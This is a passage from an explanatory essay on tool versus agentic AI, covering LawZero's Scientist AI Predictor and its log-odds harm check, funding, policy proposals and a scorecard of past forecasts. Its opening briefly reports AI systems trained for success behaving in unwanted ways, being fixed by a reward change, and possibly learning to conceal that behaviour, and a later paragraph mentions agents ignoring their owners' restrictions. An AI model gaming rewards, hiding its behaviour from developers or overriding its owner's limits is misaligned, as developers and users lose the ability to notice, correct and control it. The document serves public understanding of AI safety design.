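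These cases are good evidence that training for success can produce behaviour developers don't want. They are weaker evidence that a tool would turn into an agent, because the systems already had tasks to complete and tools to use. Cursor also fixed Composer's behaviour by changing the reward. Such behaviour is harder to fix when the developer doesn't notice it or the AI has learned to conceal it.

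### What has come of LawZero?

Bengio's answer is to train AI without ever rewarding it for influencing the world. LawZero calls the result Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues proposed the design in 2025, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the safety of its central part, the Predictor.

The process begins by rewriting the training data to separate claims from facts. If an airline claims on its website that its Oslo flights are never late, the rewritten data record that the airline made this claim on a certain date, not that the claim is true. This is meant to stop the system from absorbing the aims of the people whose text it is trained on. Gwern had noticed the underlying problem in GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text but could imitate agents convincingly.

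The Predictor then learns to estimate the probability of a statement y given a context x. Its estimate Q(y | x) should approximate Pₙ(y | x), the probability a perfectly consistent reasoner would reach by starting from a prior and updating on the n examples in the data. Training depends only on the fixed data and the prior, so a forecast that led a user to book a profitable flight would receive no more reward than one that didn't.

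Separate code, which people can inspect, uses the Predictor's answers and takes any actions. Before releasing an answer, this code uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. Bengio and colleagues measure the increase in log-odds.

| Risk if the system answers | Increase in log-odds | Result with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
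| 0.15% | 0.4 | Answer |
| 1% | 2.3 | Withhold |

This check fails if the Predictor understates the danger. The paper's central argument is that training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor. To cause serious harm, it would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. Few of the possible Predictors would do that, and the training does not favour them. For example, if harm required the same kind of error on 20 questions, and each error had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. Errors with a common cause would coincide far more often, so the argument depends heavily on the training not containing such a cause.

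Bengio and colleagues state several other limits. They specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but don't provide a finished method. Their argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that use the Predictor. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) also questions how far honesty training can ensure safety, even under a stricter definition of honesty than earlier researchers used.

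LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that this design has no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That leaves open Gwern's claim that a system limited to a fixed dataset will be less capable than one that can explore. Testing his claim would require comparing a working Scientist AI with an agent trained at similar cost. LawZero has published a theory and proposed experiments, but it is still building the system.

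LawZero's funding has grown since its launch. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation that August. In September 2026, Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million (about US$216 million), according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). At OpenAI's projected cash burn for the year, that amount would last less than two days. These backers are charities and governments, so their support shows that some public institutions want an alternative, but it doesn't show that customers would choose one.

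LawZero, which runs the most prominent non-agentic programme, also assumes that companies will keep building agents. It wants Scientist AI to replace some agents and act as a guardrail for others, checking what they are about to do and blocking harmful actions. It is also researching agentic extensions of its own. If this work makes agents safer, companies may feel able to give them more autonomy.

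### Could a society require tool AI?

*LLMs as a planning overhang* considers a simple policy of restricting agents and promoting language models used as tools, but objects that people will build agents anyway because machine-learning researchers love making things. It also considers speeding up work on agents, so that influential ones arrive before tools become extremely good at planning, an ability that a later agent could exploit.

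People don't build everything they can imagine, so agentic AI is not necessarily inevitable. In the discussion of Karnofsky's argument, one commenter compared agents to the atomic bomb and called them inevitable. Another replied that, as far as anyone knew, no country had built a cobalt bomb, a proposed weapon that would spread long-lasting radioactive fallout. The same person acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because a bomb requires huge facilities, while an agent might require only ordinary computers and the knowledge of how to build it.

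A ban on all agentic AI would have to reach individual programmers, because a harness is ordinary software and, as of 2026, anyone can download OpenClaw or Hermes Agent. It would be much easier to enforce a limit on what large companies may sell, or a rule that banks must get a person's confirmation before each payment. The bank rule would stop even a home-built travel assistant from buying a ticket on its own.

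Some proposals would limit agentic AI rather than stop it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, argues that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. Mitchell and her colleagues object most strongly to systems that can write and run their own code without human limits, but they see a place for agents that people continue to control. On the five-level scale, a Dot that waits for approval could be acceptable, while one that ignored its owner's restrictions would not be.

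Bengio also favours public control. He compares AI to nuclear weapons and told AFP, in a report carried by The Korea Times, that it needs institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards. Governments have so far restricted these properties mainly to protect children or personal data, and they haven't tried to require tool AI for everyone. The popularity of agents would make such a rule politically harder to adopt, since many people would lose something they use, but it would not show that the rule was impossible.

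### How the predictions have held up

| Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky: general AI will work as a tool by default | Right about a plain model call, wrong about the products companies would add |
| Karnofsky: powerful self-improvement will come with or after strong general AI, not before | Supported so far; agents rewrote their harnesses only once models could program well |
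| Drexler: developers will pool experience and train centrally | Supported for weights; saved notes usually belong to one user or team |
| Drexler: there is little practical reason to build broad, self-modifying agents | Counts against him in part, because people want broad assistants and some rewrite their skills |
| Sotala: someone will build agents even if safe tools exist | Supported |
| Gwern: agents will outcompete tools | Partly supported; agents have grown quickly, but tools remain in wide use |
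| Gwern: agents will also be more intelligent | Supported on some tasks, but training on fixed text went further than the essay suggests |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: more effective AIs will behave more like agents | Some support from incidents, but companies also trained and sold them as agents |

Drexler has since acknowledged that language models put broad abilities into a single system and make general agents easier to build than he had expected. This weakens his argument that a collection of separate services would be easier to build. It doesn't affect his point that a developer can give a very capable model a narrow job, which businesses do every day.

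Gwern's forecast is harder to judge because the essay sets no date. Companies that sell agents also sell chatbots, often in the same subscription, and a person may use both within an hour. If agents become reliable enough that human checks cause more errors than they catch, as happened in chess, many of the remaining tools could disappear quickly. No model met the standard for an employee in Epoch AI's recent tests, which suggests that much ordinary work has not reached that point.
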